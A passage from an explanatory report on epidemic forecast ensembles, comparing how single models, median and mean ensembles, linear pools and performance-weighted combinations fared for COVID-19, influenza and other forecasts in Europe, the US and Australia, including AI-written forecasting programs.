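| Polish cases, 1 week | 0.49 | 0.39 (EpiNow2) | 0.45 | 0.41 (MIMUW) |
| Polish cases, 2 weeks | 0.70 | 0.71 (MOCOS) | 0.72 | 0.50 (MOCOS) |
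| Polish deaths, 1 week | 0.54 | 0.53 (MOCOS) | 0.62 | 0.71 (EpiNow2) |
| Polish deaths, 2 weeks | 0.55 | 0.47 (LANL) | 0.50 | 0.54 (MOCOS) |

In autumn 2020, a single model beat the ensemble in six of the eight rows, though by a negligible margin in one of them. This supports Bracher and colleagues' conclusion that the ensemble was good but did not clearly dominate. In early 2021, a single model beat the ensemble in only three rows, again by a negligible margin in one of them.

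These comparisons favour the single models, because nobody could identify the best one until the outcomes were known. Sticking with the six single models that beat the ensemble in autumn 2020 would not have helped in early 2021, when the ensemble beat all six on the same targets and horizons. For one-week forecasts of German cases, for example, Epi1Ger's score worsened from 0.44 to 0.79, while the ensemble's improved from 0.62 to 0.59.

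A model's success with one target was also a poor guide to its success with another. In autumn 2020, EpiNow2, which estimates recent changes in R and then holds R constant, had the best score for one-week German deaths and one-week Polish cases. But its score for two-week Polish deaths was 1.48, much worse than the baseline. The ensemble's worst score in the table is 0.98.

The ensemble had better coverage than most models in autumn 2020, but its intervals were still too narrow. Across the four combinations of country and quantity, its 95% intervals contained 36 of 40 outcomes one week ahead and 29 of 36 two weeks ahead. Most component models also had intervals that were too narrow. Bracher and colleagues think an exponential smoothing model with very wide intervals helped to offset this, even though its own scores were mediocre.

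The second period was easier to forecast because restrictions in both countries were fairly stable, whereas in autumn 2020 they had changed rapidly. Over both periods combined, the ensemble's forecasts of deaths were clearly better than the individual models', except for Polish deaths four weeks ahead, where an average of human predictions did better. For cases, the ensemble was about as good as the best individual models at one and two weeks, but several models outscored it at three and four weeks.

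### Models built for one country

In the second study, individual models beat the ensemble most clearly on Polish cases at the longer horizons. Two Polish teams ran microsimulations, which model the contacts and infections of individual people. They forecast that the spring wave would peak in early April 2021, while most other models and the ensemble predicted a continued rise. The teams later explained that they had anticipated the restrictions introduced on 27 March and expected a seasonal decline. At two weeks, the MOCOS team's WIS was 30% lower than the ensemble's.

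Both teams drew on experience of earlier restrictions in Poland. That knowledge could enter the ensemble only through their forecasts, and two forecasts that differ from the majority have little influence on a median.

The Slovenian case is similar. Fošnarič and colleagues extended the SEIR model to five age groups, modelled vaccinated and unvaccinated people separately, and submitted the forecasts to the European hub. The table compares the model's relative WIS for Slovenia with the ensemble's between 1 January and 28 March 2022, with the model's score first in each cell.

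| | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 0.45 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.72 | 0.56 / 0.77 |
| Hospital admissions | 0.49 / 0.61 | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.61 / 0.64 |
| Deaths | 0.73 / 0.65 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.47 / 0.54 | 0.56 / 0.62 |

The Slovenian model won ten of the twelve comparisons. Fošnarič and colleagues attribute this to its detailed treatment of vaccination and to better Slovenian data, which they used to recalibrate the model every day. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by removing the vaccination groups and forecasting again. USC-SIkJalpha, which produces forecasts for many countries, predicted cases two to four weeks ahead better than the Slovenian model did.

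The test also covered only three months and a single wave, caused by the Omicron variant. The model did not predict when the wave would start, but it forecast the peak and decline well once the team had added the new variant's characteristics. The ensemble for Slovenia was small, with nine models for cases, seven for deaths and four for hospital admissions, and the Slovenian model was one of them.

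A national team that has good data and knows local policy well may therefore forecast better than a general ensemble, especially more than two weeks ahead. But choosing such a model in advance would require a record longer than three months, because the models that did best in Germany and Poland in autumn 2020 lost their lead within a few months.

### What relative scores hide

Sherratt and colleagues evaluated the models only against each other and the baseline, so their results do not show whether the forecasts were accurate enough for a hospital to rely on.

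In the United States, forecasts of deaths got worse at longer horizons, but their scores relative to the baseline improved because the baseline got worse faster. The baseline's average WIS rose from 35.8 at one week to 70.1 at four weeks, while the lowest average for any model rose from 24.9 to 39.9. As a fraction of the baseline's score, the lowest average therefore improved from 0.70 to 0.57, even though the WIS itself was 60% higher.

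For two-week forecasts of German cases in autumn 2020, the ensemble's WIS was 2% better than the baseline's, but its median was less accurate as a point forecast. It missed by an average of 37,620 cases a week, compared with 32,690 for the baseline, whose point forecast repeats the latest count.

The intervals for cases were also unreliable at longer horizons. Over the two study periods, the ensemble's four-week-ahead 95% intervals contained the outcome in 13 of 19 weeks in Germany and only 10 of 19 in Poland. At three and four weeks, the ensemble did not beat the baseline on WIS. The US hub had similar difficulties and temporarily stopped publishing ensemble forecasts of cases more than one week ahead.

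How skilful a forecast looks can depend on the baseline it is compared with. German cases were flat for about half of the autumn study, which favoured a baseline that always predicts no change. In early 2021, cases rose or fell for long stretches, so that baseline was easy to beat. The hub also ran a rule that continued the latest growth rate whenever the last three counts had all moved in the same direction. For two-week forecasts of German cases in early 2021, the ensemble's WIS was 27% better than the no-change baseline's but only 13% better than the growth rule's.

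### Recent seasons and models written by AI

Hubs for seasonal respiratory diseases have continued to test ensembles since the pandemic. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) describes an ensemble of up to eight models that forecast doctor visits for acute respiratory infections and hospital admissions for severe ones. The ensemble's forecasts were among the best but did not consistently outperform those of individual models. Most models beat simple benchmarks, but many predicted a winter wave that was too flat and declined too early. For severe infections, they predicted the decline would start in late January, but it started in mid-February.

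*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a forecasting program. A search procedure uses each version's score to decide which to develop further. In one test, ERA forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories during the 2024–25 season more accurately than the US hub's ensemble, with an average WIS of 26 against 29. For each forecasting period, ERA chose a model based on performance over the previous six weeks.

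This retrospective test used data available on 1 May 2025, after many of the counts had been revised. The teams contributing forecasts to the hub's ensemble had only the unrevised counts available at the time.

In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) checked how much this advantage mattered. They grouped the forecasts by how much the latest count was later revised, then divided ERA's average WIS by the ensemble's in each group.

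| Later change in the latest count | Share of forecasts | ERA's WIS relative to the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All forecasts | 100% | 0.89 |

ERA and the ensemble were equally accurate where the data had barely changed, and ERA's advantage was largest where the real-time data had been most misleading. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for 20% of the total difference in scores. Bracher and Funk conclude that the revisions explain virtually all of ERA's advantage over the ensemble. ERA was also 8% better where the data changed by 1–5%, which leaves a little room for doubt. But its advantage for small revisions nearly disappeared when they grouped the forecasts by the absolute size of the change. Even without the advantage, a program written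 by AI would have matched an ensemble of expert teams, which Bracher and Funk call impressive.

AI-written models then beat the hub ensembles in real time. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, 2026) describes the test, which covered influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) in the United States during the 2025–26 season. The Google team submitted its forecasts before the outcomes were known, so they could not benefit from later revisions. According to Bracher and Funk, the team's entry topped the leaderboards for all three diseases.

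CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) covers weekly influenza forecasts from academic, industry and government teams. *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* (Shamsi, 2026) reports that CDC found Google's model the best at forecasting flu hospital admissions.

The winning entry was itself an ensemble. For 2025–26, the Google team combined several AI-written models that used different methods, whereas ERA had selected one model for each forecasting period in the retrospective test. The result shows that a hub's ensemble can lose to another ensemble with better components, but it is not a reason to return to relying on one model. It also covers only one season, and Bracher and Funk caution that relative performance can change markedly over time.

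## Which way of combining forecasts is safest?

Taking the median of the models' quantiles is the safest simple rule when many teams contribute and some forecasts may be badly wrong. A mean can do slightly better if every forecast is sensible. A linear pool, which averages probabilities instead of quantiles, can do better if the models are overconfident. Giving more weight to models with good past scores helps only while those models keep forecasting well.

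### Averaging values and averaging probabilities

*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with two normally distributed forecasts of new cases. Model A's forecast has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and model B's has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 5.

The mean of quantiles averages the models' values at each quantile level. At the 0.5 level, the values are 100 and 120, which average 110. At the 0.975 level, they are 119.6 and 129.8, which average 124.7. The median of quantiles takes the middle value at each level. With two models, it equals the mean, so the choice matters only with three or more.

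A linear pool starts from a number of cases instead of a quantile level. Model A gives an 84% chance of 110 cases or fewer and model B gives 2%, so the pool gives 43%. Repeating this for other numbers of cases produces a full probability curve, from which the hub reads off the pool's quantiles. If Fᵢ(x) is the probability that model i gives to an outcome of x or less, and wᵢ is the model's weight, the two kinds of average are

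$$F^{-1}_{\text{quantile mean}}(\tau)=\sum_i w_i F_i^{-1}(\tau), \qquad F_{\text{pool}}(x)=\sum_i w_i F_i(x).$$

With equal weights, every wᵢ is 1/K.

| Forecast | Median | 95% interval | Chance of more than 125 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 80 to 120 | 0.6% |
| Model B | 120 | 110 to 130 | 15.9% |
| Mean of quantiles | 110 | 95 to 125 | 2.3% |
| Linear pool | 113 | 84 to 128 | 8.2% |

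For a hospital that can cope with 125 cases, the risk of exceeding capacity is more than three times as high under the pool as under the quantile mean, although both combine the same two models.

The pool is wider because its variance includes the disagreement between the models. If μᵢ and σᵢ² are the mean and variance of model i's forecast, and μ̄ is the weighted average of the means, then

$$\sigma^2_{\text{pool}}=\sum_i w_i\sigma_i^2+\sum_i w_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2 .$$

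The pool's variance is the sum of the within-model and between-model parts of the formula used earlier for structural uncertainty. Here they are 62.5 and 100, so the pool's standard deviation is 12.7. The quantile mean of two normal forecasts is also normal, with a standard deviation equal to the average of theirs, here 7.5. Moving the models' centres further apart would widen the pool but not the quantile mean. For any set of forecasts, the quantile mean's variance is never larger than the pool's.

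Howerton and colleagues say the choice between quantile averaging and a linear pool depends on why the models disagree. Quantile averaging removes the differences between forecasts, which is appropriate when those differences are errors in noisy estimates of the same correct distribution. If the forecasts instead describe different futures that could each happen, the differences are real uncertainty, and a linear pool keeps them.

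The linear pool's intervals are too wide if the models already state their own uncertainty correctly. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two independent quantities, each with a variance of 1, and each of two models uses the value of a different one. Both models are well calibrated and have a forecast variance of 1. Averaging their central forecasts leaves an error variance of only 0.5, but the linear pool has an average variance of 1.5. The quantile mean has a variance of 1, so its intervals are also too wide, but less so.

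When models are overconfident, the extra width can help. Shandross and colleagues combined forecasts of weekly US influenza admissions from 42 models over the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons, using equal weights throughout. The table shows each rule's WIS as a fraction of the baseline's.

| Rule | WIS relative to baseline | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.73 | 57% | 96% |
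| Median of quantiles | 0.80 | 48% | 81% |
| Mean of quantiles | 0.84 | 46% | 78% |

The linear pool's central forecasts were no better than the median's, so its lead came from its wider intervals. It gained much of that lead in 2022–23, when influenza had a large peak at an unusual time and many models were overconfident. The two quantile rules did better in the milder season before. In short-term forecasting, linear pools have more often produced intervals that were too wide, according to Shandross and colleagues.

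England's official COVID-19 projections, which looked four to six weeks ahead, used a linear pool. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* describes the method. Each modelling group submitted quantiles from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The analysts fitted a skewed normal curve to each group's quantiles and averaged the curves with equal weights.

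### What one bad forecast does

In the earlier example of a district with a five-day infectious period, the three forecasts used R values of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, which multiply infections by 1.75, 3.06 and 5.37 over four weeks. If the last model mistakenly used an R of 1.5, its multiplier would be 16.4.

| Rule | Last model assumes R = 1.3 | Last model assumes R = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.39 | about 7.1 |
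| Geometric mean | 3.06 | 4.45 |
| Median | 3.06 | 3.06 |

One wrong parameter in one model more than doubles the mean. The geometric mean rises less because it is equivalent to averaging the three values of R before calculating the growth. The median would stay at 3.06 even if the last model's multiplier were 1,000.

In a linear pool, a third of the probability would move to around 16.4. If each model's interval is narrow, the pool's median would stay near 3, but the upper end of its 95% interval would rise to 16 or more. The pool therefore protects the central forecast from one bad model, but it doesn't protect the intervals. If two of the three models assumed an R of 1.5, the median would also be 16.4.

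The hubs regularly received bad forecasts of this kind. Ray and colleagues attribute them to software errors, wrong assumptions and models that could not cope with anomalies in the data. In mid-February 2021, for example, Ohio's latest data contained a large spike in deaths that had occurred in earlier weeks, and the forecasts that followed differed by orders of magnitude. The mean and median of the US hub's forecasts had similar scores in most weeks, but the mean occasionally failed badly, generally because of one extreme forecast. The hub had already switched from the mean to the median in July 2020.

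The European hub made the same change a year later, after highly anomalous forecasts gave its mean ensemble extremely wide intervals. Sherratt and colleagues then compared both rules over the full year. They also tried weighting models by inverse score, so that a model with half the relative WIS of another got twice the weight. The table gives the average ratio of each ensemble's score to the baseline's.

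| Target and horizon | Unweighted mean | Weighted mean | Unweighted median | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, 1 week | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Cases, 2 weeks | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Cases, 3 weeks | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Cases, 4 weeks | 1.12 | 1.07 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Deaths, 1 week | 1.81 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Deaths, 2 weeks | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Deaths, 3 weeks | 1.17 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
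| Deaths, 4 weeks | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

For deaths one week ahead, the unweighted mean scored 1.81, far worse than the baseline, while the median of the same forecasts scored 0.61. A quantile mean is guaranteed never to score worse than its members' average score, but one terrible forecast makes that average terrible too. Weighting the models fixed most of this problem with the mean for deaths up to three weeks ahead, presumably by giving little weight to the models responsible. Weighting didn't help the median at short horizons and made it slightly worse at long ones.

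A drawback of the median is that it tends to be lower than the mean, because errors in R raise forecasts more than they lower them. In the original example, the highest multiplier is 2.31 above the middle one, while the lowest is only 1.31 below it. Ray and colleagues found that the median's quantiles were also generally lower than the mean's in the US hub. This worsened the median's calibration for cases, where forecasts already tended to be too low. They still preferred the median because its overall scores were usually better and it had fewer extreme failures.

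### Weights from past scores

An equal average gives a model that has failed for months as much influence as one that has done well. The obvious remedy is to weight each model by its record. If Sᵢ is model i's average past score, and lower scores are better, inverse-score weights are

$$w_i=\frac{(1/S_i)^\lambda}{\sum_j (1/S_j)^\lambda}.$$

The basic version sets λ to 1. Three models with past scores of 10, 20 and 40 then get weights of 57%, 29% and 14%. With λ at 2, the weights become 76%, 19% and 5%. A λ of zero gives equal weights, and a very large λ gives nearly all the weight to the model with the best past score.

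Yet in economics, where forecasters have tried such schemes for decades, elaborate weights often fail to beat a plain average. Wang and colleagues credit James Stock and Mark Watson with naming this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004. The most common explanation is that the weights have to be estimated from limited data and can be wrong. Combining models reduces the dependence on any one model's parameters, but estimating weights adds new parameters.

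Two models are enough to show how. Suppose both are unbiased, with error standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of ρ. The weight on the first model that minimises the expected squared error is

$$w^*=\frac{\sigma_2^2-\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

Let the standard deviations be 10 and 12 deaths and the correlation 0.6. The best weight is then 0.72, and the variance of the combined error at any other weight w is

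$$92.2+100\,(w-0.72)^2 .$$

With the best weight, the typical error is 9.6 deaths, only 2.5% lower than the 9.85 deaths with equal weights. An estimated weight for the first model beats equal weights only if it falls between 0.5 and 0.94. With 12 independent weeks of past errors, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.28, so it will often fall outside that range. On average, using an estimated weight raises the error variance to about 100, which gives a typical error of 10 deaths, no better than using the first model alone. The forecaster would need about 19 independent weeks to match equal weights. Four-week forecasts made in successive weeks overlap, so their errors aren't independent and the record would have to be longer still. Using forecasts for 50 states helps less than 50 independent records would, because one unexpected wave can cause errors in many states at once.

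*From Many Models, One* (2025) cites work by Elliott and Liao showing that, under realistic assumptions about forecast errors, the best possible weights may improve little on a plain average, even with no error in estimating them. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) notes that estimated weights become unstable when the process that generates the data changes. During epidemics, that process changes repeatedly.

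Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, warn against concluding too much from the puzzle. They simulated pairs of models for which the best weight was known and tested whether optimised weights beat equal ones. When the best weight was 0.25 instead of 0.5, the standard test detected the advantage less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000 observations. "No significant difference" may therefore just mean that the record is too short. They also show that estimating the models' parameters and the weights in a single step avoids the problem. A hub cannot do this because it receives finished forecasts from separate teams.

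### Trained weights in the US and European hubs

Ray and colleagues call an ensemble "trained" if it uses past scores to choose or weight its members, and "untrained" if it treats all models equally. Their main trained versions took the ten models with the best relative WIS over the previous 12 weeks and gave model m the weight

$$w_m=\frac{e^{-\theta\,\mathrm{rWIS}_m}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta\,\mathrm{rWIS}_j}}.$$

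Each week they chose the value of θ that would have given the ensemble its best score over those 12 weeks. A θ of zero gives the models equal weight. With a θ of 5, models with relative WIS of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 would get 67%, 24% and 9% of the weight.

They used these weights in a weighted mean and a weighted median. To find a weighted median, a forecaster sorts the models' values, adds up their weights from the lowest value, and takes the value at which the sum reaches half the total. A model with more than half the weight therefore determines the result almost alone, and the median no longer protects against that model's mistakes.

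Ray and colleagues developed the methods on forecasts from July 2020 to April 2021, when trained ensembles beat the plain median for both cases and deaths. They then evaluated the methods, unchanged, on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. Trained weights still helped with deaths, for which a few models, including Karlen-pypm and UMass-MechBayes, were consistently good. But for state-level cases, the two trained ensembles did much worse than the plain median, with average WIS worse by roughly 2,000 and 2,400.

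The trained ensembles' problems came mostly near the peaks of waves. In July 2021, Karlen-pypm was the only model in the US hub to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. It then predicted continued growth as the wave subsided, and within weeks it had the worst score. A hub can score a forecast only once it has the outcome, so the trained ensembles raised this model's weight just as its forecasts were going wrong. The same happened with another model, JHUAPL-Bucky, in the Omicron wave of January 2022.

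Ray and colleagues also calculated which weights would have been best each week. These changed so much that one week's best weights gave little guidance for the next. Choosing weights was easier for deaths because the models that made good use of recent case counts kept doing so. For cases, the best recent forecasts often came from models that just continued the current trend, and giving those models more weight made the ensemble overshoot further when the trend ended.

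In a retrospective test, capping any one model's weight at 0.2 to 0.3 greatly improved forecasts of cases made with trained weights, mostly near peaks. A cap of about 0.3 or higher made little difference for deaths. The US hub adopted trained weights for its official forecasts of deaths in November 2021 and added a cap of 0.3 in January 2022. Ray and colleagues chose the cap after seeing how the earlier weights had failed, so the test probably overstates the cap's benefit.

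In Europe, the same trained methods did worse than the plain median for both cases and deaths. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so selecting the top ten overall left many countries with few models. Ray and colleagues suspect that this caused much of the difference in performance.

### Ten rules for US deaths

In the first months of a pandemic, models have almost no track record on which to base weights. In *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality*, Taylor and Taylor (2020) found that only two of 36 teams had usable forecasts for every state and week of the evaluation. They therefore compared only rules that need no past scores. The plain mean did well in places with many deaths, while the median and some forms of trimming were better elsewhere.

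By January 2022, Taylor and Taylor had enough data to test weights too. *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality* (Taylor and Taylor, 2022) compared ten ways of combining forecasts from 60 models for the United States, its states and the District of Columbia. These included the mean, the median, inverse-score weights and symmetric trimming, which drops an equal number of the highest and lowest values before averaging. The median is the most extreme form of symmetric trimming. They also tried the "envelope", which runs from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound, and using only the model with the best record so far.

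The table compares six of the rules with the plain mean, across all locations and all four horizons. Positive percentages mean the rule scored better than the plain mean.

| Rule | Weekly deaths, WIS | Weekly deaths, 95% interval | Cumulative deaths, WIS | Cumulative deaths, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | +6.6 | +8.3 | +43.2 | +65.2 |
| Symmetric trimming | +3.8 | +7.0 | +39.9 | +60.4 |
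| Inverse-score weights, λ = 1 | +3.8 | +11.7 | +23.3 | +32.4 |
| Inverse-score weights, λ fitted | +3.0 | +8.9 | +23.5 | +22.5 |
| Best model so far | −19.7 | −20.1 | +17.5 | +25.2 |
| Envelope | −252.4 | −222.6 | −318.1 | −46.2 |

For weekly deaths, the sensible combination rules performed similarly, and inverse-score weights gave the best 95% intervals. For cumulative deaths, the median did much better than the other rules because extreme forecasts were much more common, especially later on. The median beat the mean by 9% in the first half of the evaluation and by 66% in the second. Inverse-score weights also did poorly, because a model with a good record can submit one absurd forecast and distort the weighted mean.

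Fitting λ to past data brought little or no benefit. For weekly deaths, the weighted ensemble with fitted λ was 5.7% better than the plain mean in the first half of the evaluation and 2.9% worse in the second, even though it had more data to fit by then. With λ fixed at 1, the weighted ensemble was better than the plain mean in both halves.

An intermediate study by Taylor and Taylor, covering 40 weeks up to January 2021, had ranked the methods differently. Inverse-score weights performed best overall, and the mean beat the median after the first ten weeks. That study used a different set of models and a shorter period, and Taylor and Taylor conclude that the ranking depends on how many extreme forecasts the data contain. Hubs can't know that number in advance, which is a good reason to prefer the median. It prevented very large errors when extreme forecasts were common and lost little or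 no accuracy when they were rare.

### Weights that adapt day by day

Weights that respond faster might follow changes in the models' performance. Karami and colleagues tested this with methods borrowed from the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler must learn which of several slot machines pays best while playing them. These methods are designed to favour models that have done well recently without dropping the rest.

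The ten component models were SIR, SEIR, three growth curves, ARIMA, a random walk with drift, exponential growth, Holt's method and simple exponential smoothing, which carries forward a smoothed level with no trend. The models forecast daily US cases in three waves: summer 2020, winter 2020–21, and July to October 2021. Each wave had two kinds of calibration window, one fixed at ten days and one that grew from 30 to 80 days, with two forecast horizons for each kind, giving 12 settings in all.

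The most successful method, EXP3, starts with equal weights. For each day in the calibration window, it picks one model at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights. The model receives a reward r between 0 and 1, where 1 means that it fitted that day's count best of the ten and 0 means worst. If the model's probability of selection was p, EXP3 multiplies its weight by

$$e^{\eta r/p}$$

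and rescales all the weights so that they sum to one. Dividing by p compensates models that are rarely picked. The learning rate η controls the speed of adjustment and is about 0.21 for ten models and ten days. A model that starts at 10% and fits best on the first day it is picked jumps to 49%. Such jumps depend heavily on luck, but Karami and colleagues ran the procedure separately on each of their 300 noisy copies of the data, so much of the luck averages out.

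For each copy, they averaged each model's weights over the calibration window and used these averages in two ways. The deterministic version takes a weighted average of the ten forecasts. The stochastic version picks one model at random for each future day, using the weights as probabilities, so it behaves like a linear pool.

| Method | Mean WIS | Typical error of the central forecast (RMSE) | Coverage of 95% intervals |
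|---|---|---|---|
| EXP3, stochastic | 24,439 | 42,718 | 90.8% |
| EXP3, deterministic | 24,773 | 41,817 | 81.8% |
| Inverse-WIS weights | 24,915 | 40,029 | 75.8% |
| Simple exponential smoothing alone | 25,152 | 37,794 | 52.6% |
| Equal weights | 25,381 | 41,220 | 76.3% |
| Persistence | 26,450 | 42,088 | 73.9% |

Stochastic EXP3 had the best average WIS, but it was only 3.7% better than equal weights and 2.8% better than simple exponential smoothing, a model with one parameter. Exponential smoothing had the most accurate central forecasts, but its 95% intervals were too narrow and contained barely half of the outcomes. The stochastic EXP3 intervals were almost four times as wide and still contained fewer than 95% of them.

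No method was consistently best. Stochastic EXP3 beat equal weights in six of the 12 settings, and deterministic EXP3 did so in nine. Individual models had the best WIS in nine settings: simple exponential smoothing in five, Holt's method in three and ARIMA in one. Deterministic EXP3 had the best WIS in the other three. Stochastic EXP3 had the best average, although it did not come first in any setting.

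Most of the small gain over equal weights probably came from pooling the forecasts rather than from learning the weights. Another of the methods, ε-greedy, picks a random model with probability ε and otherwise the one with the smallest error so far. With ε at 1, it always picks at random, and its stochastic version becomes an equally weighted linear pool. Karami and colleagues included this case when they checked how much their settings mattered, and its mean WIS was 24,642. Switching from an equally weighted average to an equally weighted pool therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement from 25,381 to 24,439. Learned weights account for the rest, which is less than 1% of the score.

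The settings also mattered about as much as the method. Deterministic EXP3's mean WIS ranged from 24,008 to 25,447 depending on the learning rate, a larger difference than that between stochastic EXP3 and equal weights. A team working in real time would not know which rate was best.

The data were final counts, so the weights were not tested on the revisions that make real-time forecasting harder. The rewards also measure how closely a model fits the calibration window, not how well it forecasts. A flexible growth curve can fit past data closely and still forecast the next day poorly. Karami and colleagues chose this shortcut because ten days of data are too few to split into a fitting period and a test period. They present adaptive weights as a complement to simple averages, not a replacement.

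### Choosing a rule

An open hub should start with the unweighted median, especially early in an epidemic, when it has no past scores to use and cannot easily tell an absurd forecast from a correct warning. Removing extreme forecasts by hand is risky for the same reason. In July 2021, a strict filter could have excluded the only model that predicted the Delta wave.

A mean of quantiles is reasonable for a small group of models whose forecasts someone checks each week. With three or four models, the median discards much of the information, while the mean lets one well-informed model change the result. The people checking the forecasts need to catch errors like the R of 1.5, because taking the mean does not remove them.

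The linear pool suits decisions that depend on unlikely but serious outcomes, such as running out of hospital beds, if the models tend to be overconfident. It also suits projections of what would happen under different policies. Events rarely match any one scenario, so past scores are little help in choosing a rule for combining these projections. Howerton and colleagues advise choosing according to what the disagreement between models represents. If the models differ because nobody knows how a new variant behaves, the combined forecast should keep that spread. If a few extreme models would make the pool too wide, trimming their probabilities first is a compromise. A trimmed pool performed best for longer-term COVID-19 projections in the United States.

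Performance weights are worth trying when the same models have forecast the same places through several waves and their ranking has been stable, as it was for US deaths. A weighted median with a cap on each model's weight limits the harm if the ranking later changes. Ray and colleagues advise hubs to change their method only after the new one has performed steadily on forecasts made in real time.

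## How many models are needed, and must they be of different kinds?

Four to six sound models provide most of the accuracy an ensemble can offer. Adding more mainly lowers the risk of having picked a poor set. The models' errors need to differ, but researchers have found little evidence that this requires mixing different types of model.

### A small mixed ensemble in Australia

The Australian consortium had only four teams, but their models differed widely. Moss and colleagues evaluated about 100,000 of the consortium's forecasts, which were made between July 2020 and December 2022 and predicted daily cases one to 28 days ahead.

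Forecasts from the two SEIR models, built by the Defence Science and Technology Group and the University of Melbourne, depend on how many people each team believes are still susceptible. The teams made different assumptions about immunity and R.

In the University of Adelaide's branching process, chance matters a great deal when cases are few. If each case infects 1.2 others on average (R = 1.2), with the number following a Poisson distribution, an outbreak of five cases has about a 15% chance of dying out by itself, whereas the basic SIR equations would predict growth every time. The simplest branching processes do not account for the supply of susceptible people running out, so growth continues unless R changes.

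When Australia vaccinated most of its adults in 2021, the Defence and Melbourne teams had to add vaccination to their models. Monash University's autoregressive model didn't need this change because the international case counts it used already reflected the effects of vaccination.

In June 2022, the transmission models predicted a rise in cases that a model using only past counts could not have predicted. Cases were falling, and the forecasts issued on 11 June predicted further falls in every state and territory. Five days later, the consortium received genetic data from New South Wales and could estimate how much faster the new Omicron BA.5 variant was spreading than earlier ones. The teams added this estimate to the transmission models, and the next forecasts predicted rises everywhere, although total counts did not yet show any. Cases began to rise later that month.

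Each team supplied 2,000 simulated paths of future cases, and the consortium drew equally from every team's paths. The result is an equally weighted linear pool. Moss and colleagues scored it with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which the WIS approximates. They applied it to the logarithms of the counts, so that it measures something close to relative error. A team's skill against the ensemble is

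$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CRPS}_{\text{team}}}{\mathrm{CRPS}_{\text{ensemble}}},$$

so a skill of −0.19 means a score 19% worse than the ensemble's. The table covers days with at least one reported case.

| Team | Type of model | Median skill against the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Monash | autoregressive | 0.002 |
| Melbourne | SEIR | −0.07 |
| Defence | SEIR | −0.14 |
| Adelaide | branching process | −0.19 |

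On a typical day with cases, the Monash model was as good as the ensemble. But nearly half of the observations were days without cases. During long stretches of such days, the three transmission models had median skills of 0.75 to 0.97, far better than the ensemble. The ensemble's error on those days presumably came from the Monash model, which must have given some probability to new cases. Pooling limited this error. If two of three models correctly put all their probability on zero cases, the pool's CRPS is only a ninth of the third model's.

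A model's skill could also reverse within a wave. In Victoria's 2020 wave, the Melbourne model had a mean skill of −0.37 before the August peak, when it projected continued exponential growth. Its mean skill was 0.31 after the peak, when it confidently predicted a decline while the Monash and Adelaide forecasts tended to be too high. Across the later waves, no model was consistently the most accurate or the least biased around the peaks, and a model's recent rank did not reliably predict its next one. When the models' coverage differed markedly, the ensemble's coverage was similar to or better than the best model's.

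The ensemble ranked first or second in two-thirds of comparisons, while the three models competing against it would have ranked that high about 44% of the time on average. The ensemble also ranked in the top three 98.7% of the time, but this is weak evidence of skill because a linear pool's CRPS can never be worse than its members' average, so a pool of three models cannot come last of four.

The ensemble contained two to four models, with an average of 3.03. All four teams contributed at the same time only around the first Omicron wave, when the forecasts were at their worst, so these results cannot show whether a fourth model helped.

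### What each additional model adds

Forecast hubs have enough models to test the effect of ensemble size. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles*, used five sets of US forecasts: COVID-19 cases, hospital admissions and deaths, influenza admissions, and doctor visits for influenza-like illness. In each set, they kept the 15 to 23 models that had made more than 90% of the possible forecasts and built every possible equally weighted ensemble of each size. The 21 models for influenza admissions, for example, can form 5,985 ensembles of four and 116,280 of seven.

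Every ensemble of more than three models had a better average score than the baseline. For influenza admissions, increasing the size from four models to seven improved the average score by only 2%, but the interquartile range of the scores (the spread of the middle half) shrank by 56.5%. An unlucky choice of models therefore did much less harm in an ensemble of seven.

For example, suppose that five of the 21 models give forecasts that are far too high, the other 16 are sound, and a hub takes the median of a randomly chosen set of them.

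| Number of models in the ensemble | Chance that the bad models form a majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24% |
| 3 | 13% |
| 5 | 6% |
| 7 | 2.5% |
| 9 | 0.6% |

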